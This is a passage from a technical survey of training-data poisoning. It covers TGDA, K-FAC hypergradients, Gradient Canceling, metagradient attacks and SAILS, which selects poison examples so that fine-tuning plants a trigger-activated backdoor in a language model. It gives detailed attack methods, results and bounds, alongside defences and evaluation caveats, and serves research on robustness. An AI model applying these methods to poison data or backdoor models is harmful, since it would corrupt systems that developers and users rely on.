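Optimising poisoned points one at a time takes longer as the budget grows. Lu and colleagues instead train a second neural network, the generator, to produce the poison. It takes a clean image and its label and outputs an altered image, which keeps the original label. If $\theta$ denotes the generator's parameters, the attacker applies the chain rule once more and updates $\theta$ instead of the pixels:

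$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \left(\frac{\partial D_p}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} B^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_t)$$

The number of parameters in $\theta$ doesn't depend on how many poisoned images the attacker wants. Because all the images share these parameters, the attacker can optimise the images together.

Before the attack, Lu and colleagues train the generator to reproduce its input, so that its first outputs look like real images. Without this step, the images looked unnatural and the damage to logistic regression fell from 2.79 to 0.26 points. The attack doesn't limit how far the images can change after that. The poisoned images for logistic regression were visibly altered, though those for the networks still looked much like ordinary images.

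### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues used all ten classes of both datasets, setting aside 30% of the training images as the attacker's validation set. They then trained new victims from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together. These are the test accuracies on MNIST with a 3% budget, with the attack's running time in hours:

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
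|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
| Label flips | 90.83% | 97.99% | 99.12% |
| Min-max | 89.80% (0.7) | 98.07% (13) | 99.55% (63) |
| Improved min-max | 89.56% (19) | 97.82% (73) | 99.05% (246) |
| Back-gradient | 89.82% (27) | 97.67% (239) | 99.02% (2,153) |
| TGDA | 89.56% (1.1) | 96.54% (15) | 98.02% (75) |

Min-max is an older zero-sum attack. Its improved version also requires the poison to have a low loss under a target model that the attacker chooses in advance. Both were designed for convex learners. The improved version does the same damage as TGDA against logistic regression, but only TGDA has much effect on the neural networks. Against the convolutional network, the back-gradient attack ran for the equivalent of 90 days and caused about 11 extra errors on 10,000 test images, while TGDA caused 111 in about three days.

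On CIFAR-10, TGDA reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy from 69.4% to 65.2% and a ResNet-18's from 95.0% to 89.4%, roughly doubling the ResNet-18's error rate. MetaPoison, adapted to reduce overall accuracy, left the two networks at 68.1% and 92.9%. TGDA took 162 hours for ResNet-18, compared with MetaPoison's 108, even after Lu and colleagues split the dataset into eight parts and attacked each on its own GPU.

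Even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, TGDA lowered the MNIST convolutional network's accuracy by only 4.8 points.

The transfer results suggest that the search was far from optimal. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison made for logistic regression. Poison made for logistic regression barely affected the networks. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would therefore do best using the convolutional network as a surrogate, at least on MNIST.

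Lu and colleagues found that most defences had little effect. They tried removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss and, separately, the 3% with the greatest estimated influence. The gradient-based defence SEVER did better but still left the convolutional network 0.98 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 1.11 points without a defence.

### Replacing the Hessian solve with K-FAC

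Most of TGDA's extra computation comes from solving a linear system with the Hessian at every attacker update. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaces this step with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a curvature approximation that is much easier to invert.

K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $a_i$ for training example $i$ by a weight matrix, and let $s_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC approximates the layer's curvature matrix as

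$$H_{\text{layer}} \approx C_{\text{out}} \otimes C_{\text{in}}, \qquad C_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i a_i^\top, \qquad C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i s_i^\top$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, a large matrix containing every product of an entry of $C_{\text{out}}$ with an entry of $C_{\text{in}}$. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two small inverses. To apply it to a vector, the attacker arranges the vector as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as the layer's weights and computes

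$$C_{\text{out}}^{-1}\, V\, C_{\text{in}}^{-1}$$

A layer with 784 inputs and 784 outputs has 614,656 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 378 billion entries. The two small matrices together have 1.2 million.

This saving depends on several simplifications. K-FAC ignores the curvature between layers and treats a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. It approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian, which has the advantage of ruling out negative curvature. The matrices can still be singular, so Liao and colleagues add damping.

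They put K-FAC into TGDA and repeated the poisoning test with a 3% budget, averaging over five runs:

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Drop with Hessian solve | Drop with K-FAC | Hours, Hessian → K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.34% | 2.78 points | 5.40 points | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.02% | 1.48 points | 3.99 points | 7.3 → 3.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.30% | 2.04 points | 3.44 points | 21.5 → 6.2 |

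K-FAC made the attack faster and stronger. In the same test, BOME, which uses no second derivatives, took about as long as K-FAC but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.2 points. The CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable with the 4.3-point drop from 2022 because the victim models were different, as their clean accuracies show.

K-FAC may have done more damage than conjugate gradient partly because conjugate gradient is also approximate when it stops after a few iterations. In a separate test on linear regression with 500 parameters and 100 examples, ten iterations of conjugate gradient left an error of 7.8% in the inverse, compared with 0.8% for K-FAC. This test favours K-FAC, which is exact in theory for linear models with squared error. Better curvature estimates may not explain all of the improvement, since the two methods can also produce attacker updates of different sizes.

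Liao and colleagues also tested K-FAC in an attack that perturbs a whole dataset. The attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42%, compared with 78% for a similar attack using conjugate gradient. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy more, to 33%, and took less than half an hour, compared with 3.8 hours for the K-FAC attack.

### Gradient Canceling: choosing the bad weights first

TGDA looks for harmful poison without knowing in advance which weights training will produce. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker first chooses the weights $w_{\text{tar}}$ of a harmful model, then looks for poison that makes training produce them.

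Lu and colleagues choose the target with a method called gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC). It takes the clean model and changes its weights to reduce accuracy, within a limit on the size of the change. The attacker then fixes these weights and minimises

$$\min_{D_p \in \Phi} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \big\| g_c(w_{\text{tar}}) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w_{\text{tar}}) \big\|^2$$

If this reaches zero, the poison's gradient exactly cancels the clean data's, and the target weights satisfy the stationarity condition. Lu and colleagues start from randomly chosen clean images, keep their labels, and use projected gradient descent. With $n$ clean examples, the update for poisoned image $x_j$ is

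$$x_j \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\Big(x_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\, B_j^\top \big(g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p\big)\Big)$$

where $B_j$ is the derivative of that image's loss gradient with respect to its pixels.

Instead of simulating the victim's training, the attacker checks a condition at the target weights. These weights never change, so the attacker computes $g_c$ once and doesn't train any model during the search. The attacker also doesn't need an inverse Hessian, because they no longer need to know how the trained weights respond to the poison.

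Witches' Brew also compares gradients at fixed weights, but it uses clean weights and matches only the gradients' direction. Gradient Canceling uses the weights the attacker wants the victim to reach, and needs both the direction and the length to be right. Gradient matching does not guarantee that training will reach any particular model.

### Why training may not end at the target

For a neural network, a zero gradient identifies only a stationary point, which training may never reach. The two-parameter network with prediction $abx$ is an extreme case. At its saddle point, $a = b = 0$, the gradient is zero for every training set, so an attacker who targeted these weights would need no poison to cancel the gradient. A model with these weights predicts zero for every input, but gradient descent on the clean example almost never ends there.

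An attacker therefore has to retrain a model to find out whether the poison works. Lu and colleagues trained from scratch with the same random seed for every attack, so their results don't show how much the damage varies with the starting weights. The table below gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points. The first three victim models were trained on MNIST, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet.

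| Victim | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 | 67.0 |
| Fully connected network | 1.5 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 | 20.2 |

Gradient Canceling did at least twice as much damage as either other attack at 3%, so earlier attacks caused small drops partly because their searches were weak. Its advantage also comes partly from looser limits on the poison images, whose pixel values could fall outside the range found in real ones. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poison to the clean data's range, the drop at 3% fell from 23 to 11 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. A 2025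 comparison that allows only valid images is therefore important for judging the method.

SEVER was more effective here than against TGDA. It reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.6 points without clipping, and from 5.9 to 4.4 with it. Lu and colleagues also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains separate models on small parts of the data and takes a vote. With a budget of 0.8%, using 1,200 models cut the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 2.8 to 1.7 points. But the defence lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by 3.6 points, more than the attack did.

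### The reachability threshold

An attacker with too small a budget cannot reach some target weights. Lu and colleagues call a target reachable at ratio $\varepsilon$ if some allowed poison makes the combined gradient zero at those weights, and they derive a minimum ratio that requires no training to calculate.

Take logistic regression with two classes and no penalty, and multiply the stationarity condition by the target weights:

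$$w^\top g_c + \varepsilon\, w^\top g_p = 0$$

For a single example with margin $m = y\, w^\top x$, the product of the weights and the loss gradient is

$$w^\top \nabla_w L = \frac{-m}{1 + e^m}$$

This expression is never lower than about −0.278, a value it reaches at $m = 1.278$. The average over the poison can't be lower either, so the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{\frac{w^\top g_c}{0.278},\; 0\right\}$$

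When $w^\top g_c$ is positive, the clean data push training to shrink the target weights, and the poison has to push the other way. Only points that the target model classifies correctly do this, and their push is limited because points near the boundary have small margins and points far from it have losses close to zero, and so little gradient. Squared error has no such limit, so in linear regression any positive share of poison can produce any weights if the poisoned values can be as large as necessary.

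Suppose the clean data consist of two points with one feature, an input of 1 with label +1 and an input of −1 with label −1. A target weight of −1 misclassifies both. At this weight the clean gradient is −0.731, so $w^\top g_c$ is 0.731 and the threshold is 2.63, which means the attacker would need more than two and a half times as many poisoned points as clean ones.

A target weight of −0.1 also misclassifies both points, but its threshold is only 0.19, so the attacker benefits from choosing a target model that is wrong but less confident. However, using so little poison requires placing the poisoned points at an input of about 12.8 with label −1, far outside the clean data. If inputs must stay between −1 and 1, the required ratio rises to 1.11. Clipping the images has the same effect, which is why the threshold can greatly understate the poison needed under realistic limits.

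Lu and colleagues confirmed the threshold on a two-dimensional dataset of 200 points, where Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to zero once the ratio reached $\tau$. They also halved the target weights for logistic regression on MNIST, which doesn't change any predictions. This lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the accuracy loss at a 3% budget from 23 to 44 points, so their original target was not the best one available.

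For two-class linear models with unrestricted poison, the threshold is usually both necessary and sufficient. For neural networks it is only necessary, because it comes from the last layer's weights and doesn't establish whether the earlier layers' gradients can also cancel. With more than two classes, the proven minimum is lower than the two-class value, and for ten classes it is only about a quarter as large. Lu and colleagues report the two-class value because it predicted their results better.

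The two-class formula gives thresholds of 0.98 to 2.48 for the five victims in the table. When the budget equalled the threshold, the retrained models' accuracy loss was within about 2.5 points of the target's. Such a budget requires roughly as many poisoned examples as clean ones, or more, which few attackers could manage. But an attack can do considerable damage well below the threshold. With only 3% poison, ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points of accuracy, more than half of the target's 21.7. The threshold limits which exact weights the attacker can produce, but other weights that need less poison may be nearly as harmful.

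### A convergence proof for convex learners

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, also begin with a target model, but their attack adds poisoned points one at a time and retrains after each:

1. Train a model $w_t$ on the clean data and all the poison found so far.
2. Find the point on which $w_t$ has a much higher loss than the target model, choosing the one with the largest difference.
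3. Add this point to the poison and return to training.

The added point is one that the target model handles well and the current model handles badly, so fitting it pulls the current model towards the target. The attacker can stop when the largest difference is small enough and doesn't have to fix the number of poisoned points in advance. Suya and colleagues use this largest difference in loss as their measure of distance between the two models. They prove that after $T$ added points it is at most

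$$\frac{r(T) + L(w_{\text{tar}}) - L(w_c)}{\gamma\, T}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss on the clean data, $w_c$ is the clean model and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. The term $r(T)$ is the regret, which in online learning theory is how much more loss a learner accumulates over a sequence of rounds than the best single model would have. A target that fits the clean data badly makes the numerator larger, so the attacker needs more points to get equally close to it.

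The proof requires a convex training loss. If the loss also can't change too abruptly as the weights change, and the regulariser is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), the regret grows only like $\log T$ and the distance shrinks at least as fast as $\log T / T$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 poisoned points would reduce this bound by a factor of about 7.5.

The attacker must also know the clean data and the training procedure, and may add points with any features and labels in the input space. The target must be a model that training could produce from some dataset. Step 2 assumes the attacker can find the point with the largest difference in loss, which is a separate optimisation problem.

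Retraining after every point is slow, but Suya and colleagues found in a test on the digits 1 and 7 that adding two copies of each point instead of one cut the running time by about half and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%. They report that their attack produced models closer to the target than the previous best attack did, for every target they tried. It was also more successful than the previous attack against chosen subgroups of the data, but about equally successful at lowering overall accuracy.

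Most of this guarantee no longer holds when the victim is a neural network. The loss isn't convex, so the regret bound doesn't apply. Training from a new random start can also produce a different model from the same data, so the models in successive rounds may not approach the target. Suya and colleagues follow earlier work in training the target on mislabelled data, but this usual method fails for networks because such data barely reduce their accuracy.

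Even for a convex learner, the theorem guarantees only that the attack will approach the chosen model. It doesn't identify the most harmful model that a given budget can produce, so an attack with a convergence proof may still be far from optimal. Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of points needed to reach a given target, which an attacker could use to judge how many poisoned points are unnecessary. But according to Lu and colleagues, this bound may be hard to calculate even for logistic regression.

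## Metagradient descent and SAILS: a full training run inside every attack step

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) trains the victim's network from start to finish before each update to the poison. It then differentiates through the whole run to get the hypergradient, which the paper calls a metagradient. By comparison, total gradient ascent estimates the effect of future training from the curvature at the current weights, and Gradient Canceling only checks whether training could stop at weights chosen in advance.

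This works for images, which an attacker can change by small amounts, but not directly for text. To poison language models, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) introduce SAILS in *Pick Your Poison*. It also uses complete training runs, but fits a predictor to their results instead of computing a gradient.

### Storing a few states and recomputing the rest

The backward pass needs every earlier state of the training run. Each state includes the weights and anything else the optimiser keeps, such as running averages of past gradients. The optimiser Adam keeps two running averages per weight, so each state of a network with a billion weights takes up 12 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and storing all the states from a run of 4,096 steps would take 49 terabytes.

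Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recomputes the others by training forward from them again. This avoids the loss of precision that comes from running the training steps in reverse. However, the repeated steps must exactly reproduce the original results, so the attacker has to fix the batch order, the random augmentations and every other source of randomness.

A simple version for 4,096 steps works like this:

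1. Train the network once and save every 64th state.
2. Return to the last saved state, repeat the steps that follow it, and keep all of their states.
3. Differentiate backwards through these steps, delete their states, and move to the previous saved state.

The attacker stores at most 128 states at a time. The second pass repeats every training step once, and differentiating a step requires running it again, so the whole procedure takes about three training runs.

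REPLAY applies the same idea recursively. It divides the run into $k$ segments, each segment into $k$ smaller ones, and so on. For $T$ training steps, this requires

$$O(k \log_k T) \text{ stored states} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \log_k T \text{ training runs}$$

The attacker chooses $k$ to trade storage against computation. For 4,096 steps, the choices include:

| Segments per level ($k$) | States stored, at most | Training runs |
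|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 13 |
| 16 | 48 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 3 |

With $k = 16$, the network with a billion weights needs 576 gigabytes of storage instead of 49 terabytes. The formula understates the computation, because differentiating a training step requires a backward pass through a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training doesn't yet support it.

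The resulting gradient is exact apart from rounding, but only for a victim with the same starting weights and batch order as the attacker's simulated run. The attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or batch order, so in the poisoning test Engstrom and colleagues drew new starting weights and reshuffled the data before every update to the poison.

### Why an exact gradient can be useless

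When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help the search. Infinite values can arise because unrolling multiplies the derivative by $I - \eta H_t$ at every training step. In the earlier regression example, this factor was 0.4, so the effects of early steps faded. In a direction where a network's loss curves downwards, $H_t$ is negative and the factor is greater than 1. If each step increases a small difference by 5% on average, 1,920 steps multiply it by more than $10^{40}$, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

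A finite gradient can be just as unhelpful. Suppose the attacker wants to increase

$$f(z) = z + 0.01 \sin(1000z)$$

The function rises steadily with small ripples, so the attacker should increase $z$. But the exact slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000z)$, which varies between −9 and 11 and is negative at 47% of points. An attacker who follows the exact slope would move the wrong way almost half the time. A cruder estimate, such as the change in $f$ over a distance of 0.1, would almost always have the right sign.

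Optimisation theory describes this problem in terms of smoothness. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is guaranteed to improve the objective unless the gradient is zero. In the example $\beta$ is 10,000, so the guarantee covers only steps of size 0.0001, and the search can get stuck on a ripple.

The finding may partly explain why approximations that took little compute worked as well as they did in earlier attacks. MetaPoison averages gradients over 24 networks and only two training steps, which probably smooths out some of the irregularities in a full run. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

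### Measuring and improving smoothness

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if small changes to the training data alter the trained weights in a steady way. To measure this, they choose a random direction $v$ in which to change the data and train three networks, on the original data, on data moved by $hv$, and on data moved by $2hv$. They then check whether each weight moves the same way in both intervals:

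$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_j d_j \, s_j}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance between the values of weight $j$ in the first and third networks. The sign $s_j$ is +1 if the weight moved in the same direction both times and −1 if it reversed. The score lies between −1 and 1, and higher values mean smoother training.

Suppose a network has two weights. Over the three training runs, one goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.5, and the other goes from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.45. Their distances are 0.5 and 0.05, so the score is $(0.5 - 0.05)/0.55 = 0.82$. The measure takes only three training runs and needs no metagradients. However, if a weight rises and then falls back to its original value, its distance is zero, so the reversal doesn't lower the score.

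They used this score to compare versions of ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The changes to the data were pixel changes in 1,000 random training images. Several design choices made training smoother:

- Placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across each batch, before the activation function instead of after it.
- Scaling down the output of the last layer.
- Using a wider network.

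The network in the poisoning test also used average pooling instead of max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small patch of the image, so a tiny change to the data can abruptly switch which value it uses. This doesn't happen with average pooling, which uses every value in the patch.

The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones. Smoothness also strongly predicted how far metagradient steps could raise the validation loss. That increase matters more to an attacker than the smoothness score. The evidence comes from one small network and one dataset, and Engstrom and colleagues chose the design by trying a fixed list of modifications, so other networks may need different changes.

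### The poisoning test on CIFAR-10

The attack follows the usual loop and uses REPLAY to compute the hypergradient of the validation loss. Each projected step uses only the sign of each component of the hypergradient, as in the attacks on whole datasets.

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, by any amount that kept pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker could also change their labels, provided each remained a valid set of class probabilities. The poisoned images therefore did not have to look natural or match their labels, unlike those in MetaPoison and Witches' Brew.

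The attack lowered the network's test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. On average, each altered training image therefore caused more than one extra error on the 10,000 test images. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on the clean data reaches 83%.

Under the same pixel limits, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points for a ResNet-18 with 3% poison. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their own requirement that every poisoned image be valid. Gradient Canceling needs poison with very large gradients, which are easier to produce with pixel values outside the normal range.

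This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. When Lu and colleagues clipped their MNIST poison to the clean data's range, it still did at least about half as much damage as the unclipped version. Clipping weakened the poison far more on CIFAR-10, and the two studies also used different networks and training procedures. Lu and colleagues kept the original labels, so if the baseline here did the same, part of the metagradient attack's advantage comes from being able to change labels.

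Engstrom and colleagues describe theirs as the first effective attack on overall accuracy. Their comparison supports this claim when the pixel limits apply, but Gradient Canceling had already done similar damage without those limits.

Stronger attacks may exist, because exact gradients can still lead to a local maximum. The search also altered a fixed set of images, although an attacker could choose which ones.

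### Transfer to ordinary training

Accuracy fell to 78% when the victim used the smooth training procedure, which the attacker designed. A real victim has no reason to use it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added the finished poison to the training set of a standard version of the network, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop seen with the smooth procedure.

The attacker can therefore use the smooth network as a surrogate, much as attackers on neural networks have used simpler models. However, the surrogate and the victim were versions of the same small network, and the attacker knew the rest of the training set. The test doesn't show how well the poison would work on a different architecture, such as VGG. In the Witches' Brew experiments, VGG was hard to attack with poison made on other networks.

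The attacker in this test knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and has validation images from the same source as the test images. They don't know the test images or the victim's random seed. The attacker must also be able to overwrite existing training data, which Lu and colleagues considered less realistic than adding new examples.

### Later uses of REPLAY

REPLAY has been more widely used for data attribution than for poisoning. Data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every example a weight in the training loss and uses REPLAY to differentiate the model's output with respect to those weights. This gives each example's exact influence for one training run, without the inverse Hessian or the assumption of converged training that earlier influence functions needed.

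According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), these estimates predict the effect of removing training data almost perfectly, and computing a metagradient costs about as much compute as training. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to measure how each demonstration affects a robot's learned behaviour. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) notes that Bergson, a software library from the research group EleutherAI, implements MAGIC.

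*Small edits, large models* (2026) tested whether the estimates depend on the order of the training data. It trained a language model on 236 documents, some of which contained Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates. In each of five random orders, the ten documents with the most influence on questions about animal welfare were all advocates' edits. The ranking of broad groups of documents can therefore stay the same when the order changes, even though each metagradient is exact for only one order.

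None of these works repeats the poisoning test. The 14-point drop still rests on one paper, one dataset and one small network.

### Poison made of text

An attacker targeting a language model can compute a hypergradient for each word's embedding, but changing the embedding slightly produces a vector that doesn't match any word.

*Winter Soldier* avoids this problem by optimising continuous parameters that define a probability distribution over tokens at each position. The attacker then samples text from these distributions. The optimised gradient is computed on the mixture of tokens, so the gradient of the sampled text matches it only approximately.

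*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) trains a second language model to write the data. For each text this model writes, the method computes a metagradient, which is how much the target model's result would change if that text counted slightly more in training. Reinforcement learning then uses the metagradients to make the writing model more likely to produce texts with the desired effect. The paper proves that, under smoothness assumptions, this approximates the true gradient for the writing model.

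In one demonstration, the writing model rephrased Wikipedia articles so that ordinary further training on them encoded a QR code in the target model's output weights. This shows that normal-looking text can produce very specific changes in a model's weights, although the demonstration was not an attack on accuracy. The choice of optimiser in the simulated training also mattered. The method worked when the data was optimised through training with Adam, but not through plain stochastic gradient descent, even when the target model later trained with Adam.

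Approximate influence functions have been less reliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, an attack by Rosser and colleagues (2026) that uses influence functions to choose and alter existing training examples. Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effect on transformers and language models weakened as training went on. This fits earlier evidence that influence estimates are more accurate for a brief update to a trained model than for a long training run.

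*TextCloak* (2026) has the same aim as the unlearnable images, but for text. It uses reinforcement learning to rewrite a data owner's text so that fine-tuning on it without permission works badly.

### Choosing a set instead of writing one

In SAILS, the attacker instead chooses which poisoned examples to use from an existing pool of candidates. This is a backdoor attack on fine-tuning, in which a victim further trains an existing language model on a smaller dataset. The poisoned examples train the model to respond in a chosen way whenever a trigger appears in its input.

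Muhamed and colleagues hold everything else fixed, including the model, the clean data, the trigger, the desired response and the number of poisoned examples. If $S$ is the set of poisoned examples, $k$ is their number (not the $k$ in REPLAY) and $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool, the outer problem is

$$\max_{S \subseteq \mathcal{P},\; |S| = k} R(S)$$

where $R(S)$ is the attack success rate after fine-tuning, the share of new inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's response. The attacker solves the inner problem by running it, so each value of $R(S)$ costs a complete fine-tuning run. Testing every set is impossible, since there are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine examples from a pool of 900.

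SAILS therefore trains a small language model to predict the outcome from the text of a whole poison set, using data from a few hundred fine-tuning runs on random sets. The predictor then ranks very many new sets, and the attacker fine-tunes on only the most promising ones. The results of those runs improve the predictor for the next round. Finally, the attacker keeps the set that did best in a real run, regardless of how the predictor ranked it.

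### A range from 3% to 80%

Muhamed and colleagues ran three main tests on LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which set of examples the attacker used. The 80% came from a set chosen by SAILS, while random sets in the same test averaged 20%.

Most previous evaluations choose poisoned examples at random, which can make a model look much safer than it is. In a smaller version of one test, 82% of random sets never produced the attacker's response, so an evaluator who tried only a few could easily conclude that the attack doesn't work.

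The smaller versions of the three tests allow the fairest comparison of methods. These are the average success rates:

| How the attacker chose the set | Fine-tuning runs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average result | 1,500 | 24% |
| Random, best set found | 1,500 | 56% |
| Influence scores for single examples | 10 | 40% |
| Influence scores for single examples | 1,500 | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 77% |
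| Adding the best example one at a time | 1,600 to 4,500 | 78% |

Muhamed and colleagues report a 30-percentage-point advantage over the strongest influence methods, but this compares 1,500 runs with 10. With equal numbers of runs, the gap is 21 points. The table also shows the best version of SAILS for each test. Two ways of searching with the predictor averaged about 72% and 73% across all three tests, still well above 56%.

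Other methods sometimes found stronger attacks than SAILS. In one test, adding examples one at a time reached 97%, compared with 92% for SAILS. On a much smaller language model, reinforcement learning guided by real fine-tuning runs reached 74% and SAILS reached 68%, but SAILS needed about one-eighteenth as many runs.

### Why adding up single-example scores fails

One shortcut is to estimate how much each example would help by itself and choose those with the highest scores. Influence functions and MAGIC both support this approach because they score each training example individually. Muhamed and colleagues point out that the scores may be inaccurate and that the examples' combined effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

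The success of a set combines the separate effects of its examples with their interactions:

$$R(S) = r_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \text{effects of larger groups}$$

Here $r_0$ is the success rate without any poison, $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ by itself, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of using $i$ and $j$ together. A negative $b_{ij}$ means the two examples are redundant, and a positive one means they do more together than separately. Adding up the scores of single examples leaves out every term after the $a_i$. More accurate scores can't fix this, because the missing terms describe pairs and larger groups.

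Suppose the attacker can choose two examples. Examples A and B each raise success by 20 percentage points on their own, and C and D each raise it by 18. A and B don't interact, so together they raise it by 40 points. C and D add another 10 points when they appear together, so they raise it by 46. An attacker who scores each example separately would choose A and B, even if every score were perfect. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, when the measure of success has no upper limit, the loss from this kind of mistake can be arbitrarily large.

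The examples interacted strongly in the experiments. In one test, the attacker built a set by adding the best available example at each step. Success was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best alone reached only 49% together, and four copies of the single best example reached 0%.

Choosing varied examples helped the influence methods, but they still did worse than SAILS. In a larger version of the same test, their best result with a penalty on similar examples was 76%, compared with 80% for SAILS. In another test, it was 49%, compared with 69%.

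Searching a larger pool for high influence scores could weaken the attack. On the smaller language model, Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples. The best influence scores rose, but the attack success of the chosen sets fell from 36% to 16%. With more candidates, the search finds more examples whose scores are too high by mistake. This is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimises it. With the larger pool, the attack success of SAILS rose from 60% to 68%.

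The metagradient attack on images has the same problem, since a gradient also treats the effects of separate changes as additive. But the attack changes all 1,000 images slightly and then retrains, so each new gradient reflects the current state of the other images. A method that ranks examples once and picks the top few makes one large change and can't correct for interactions.

### A bound on what the shortlist can miss

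The SAILS predictor can also be wrong, which is why the attacker tests a shortlist instead of trusting the highest score. Muhamed and colleagues derive a limit on how much attack success this can lose. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be all the sets that the predictor scores in one round, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the shortlist with the highest predicted success $\hat R$. If $S_{\text{best}}$ is the best set in $\mathcal{Q}$ and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the best in $\mathcal{A}$, then

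$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{out}}) \;\le\; \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat R(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in \mathcal{A}} \big[\hat R(S) - R(S)\big]_+$$

Here $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The difference on the left is the shortlist regret. The terms on the right are the amount by which the predictor underestimates the best set and the smallest amount by which it overestimates any set on the shortlist.

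The proof is short. If the best set is on the shortlist, the attacker finds it and the regret is zero. If not, every set $S$ on the shortlist must have a predicted score at least as high as that of $S_{\text{best}}$. The true gap between them is

$$\big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat R(S_{\text{best}})\big] + \big[\hat R(S_{\text{best}}) - \hat R(S)\big] + \big[\hat R(S) - R(S)\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, so the gap is at most the sum of the other two. The attacker keeps the best set on the shortlist, so the bound holds for whichever $S$ makes it smallest.

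For example, suppose the best set would succeed 80% of the time, but the predictor gives it 70% and it is left off the shortlist. Another set on the shortlist has a predicted success of 75% and a true success of 72%. The bound is 10 + 3 = 13 points, and the actual loss is at most 8. This holds even if the predictions for the other sets on the shortlist are much too high.

If every prediction is within $\eta$ of the truth, the regret is at most $2\eta$. The exact worst case is smaller when the scores are well separated. Ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%, it is

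$$\big[\,2\eta - (q_1 - q_{m+1})\,\big]_+$$

where $q_1$ is the highest predicted score and $q_{m+1}$ is the highest one left off a shortlist of $m$ sets. If predictions can be wrong by 10 points and these scores differ by 15, the attacker loses at most 5 points.

The bound doesn't cover sets outside $\mathcal{Q}$, so it can't prove that an attack is optimal. It also depends on prediction errors that the attacker can't fully measure without testing every set. These errors are likely to be largest for the highest-scoring sets, because random training data rarely include them. If the shortlist represents the top one in 50,000, a sample of 500 random sets has about a 1% chance of including one from that group. Adding the shortlisted sets to the predictor's training data helps correct this and raised attack success by about 3 to 8 points over using only random sets.

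### How far the SAILS results carry

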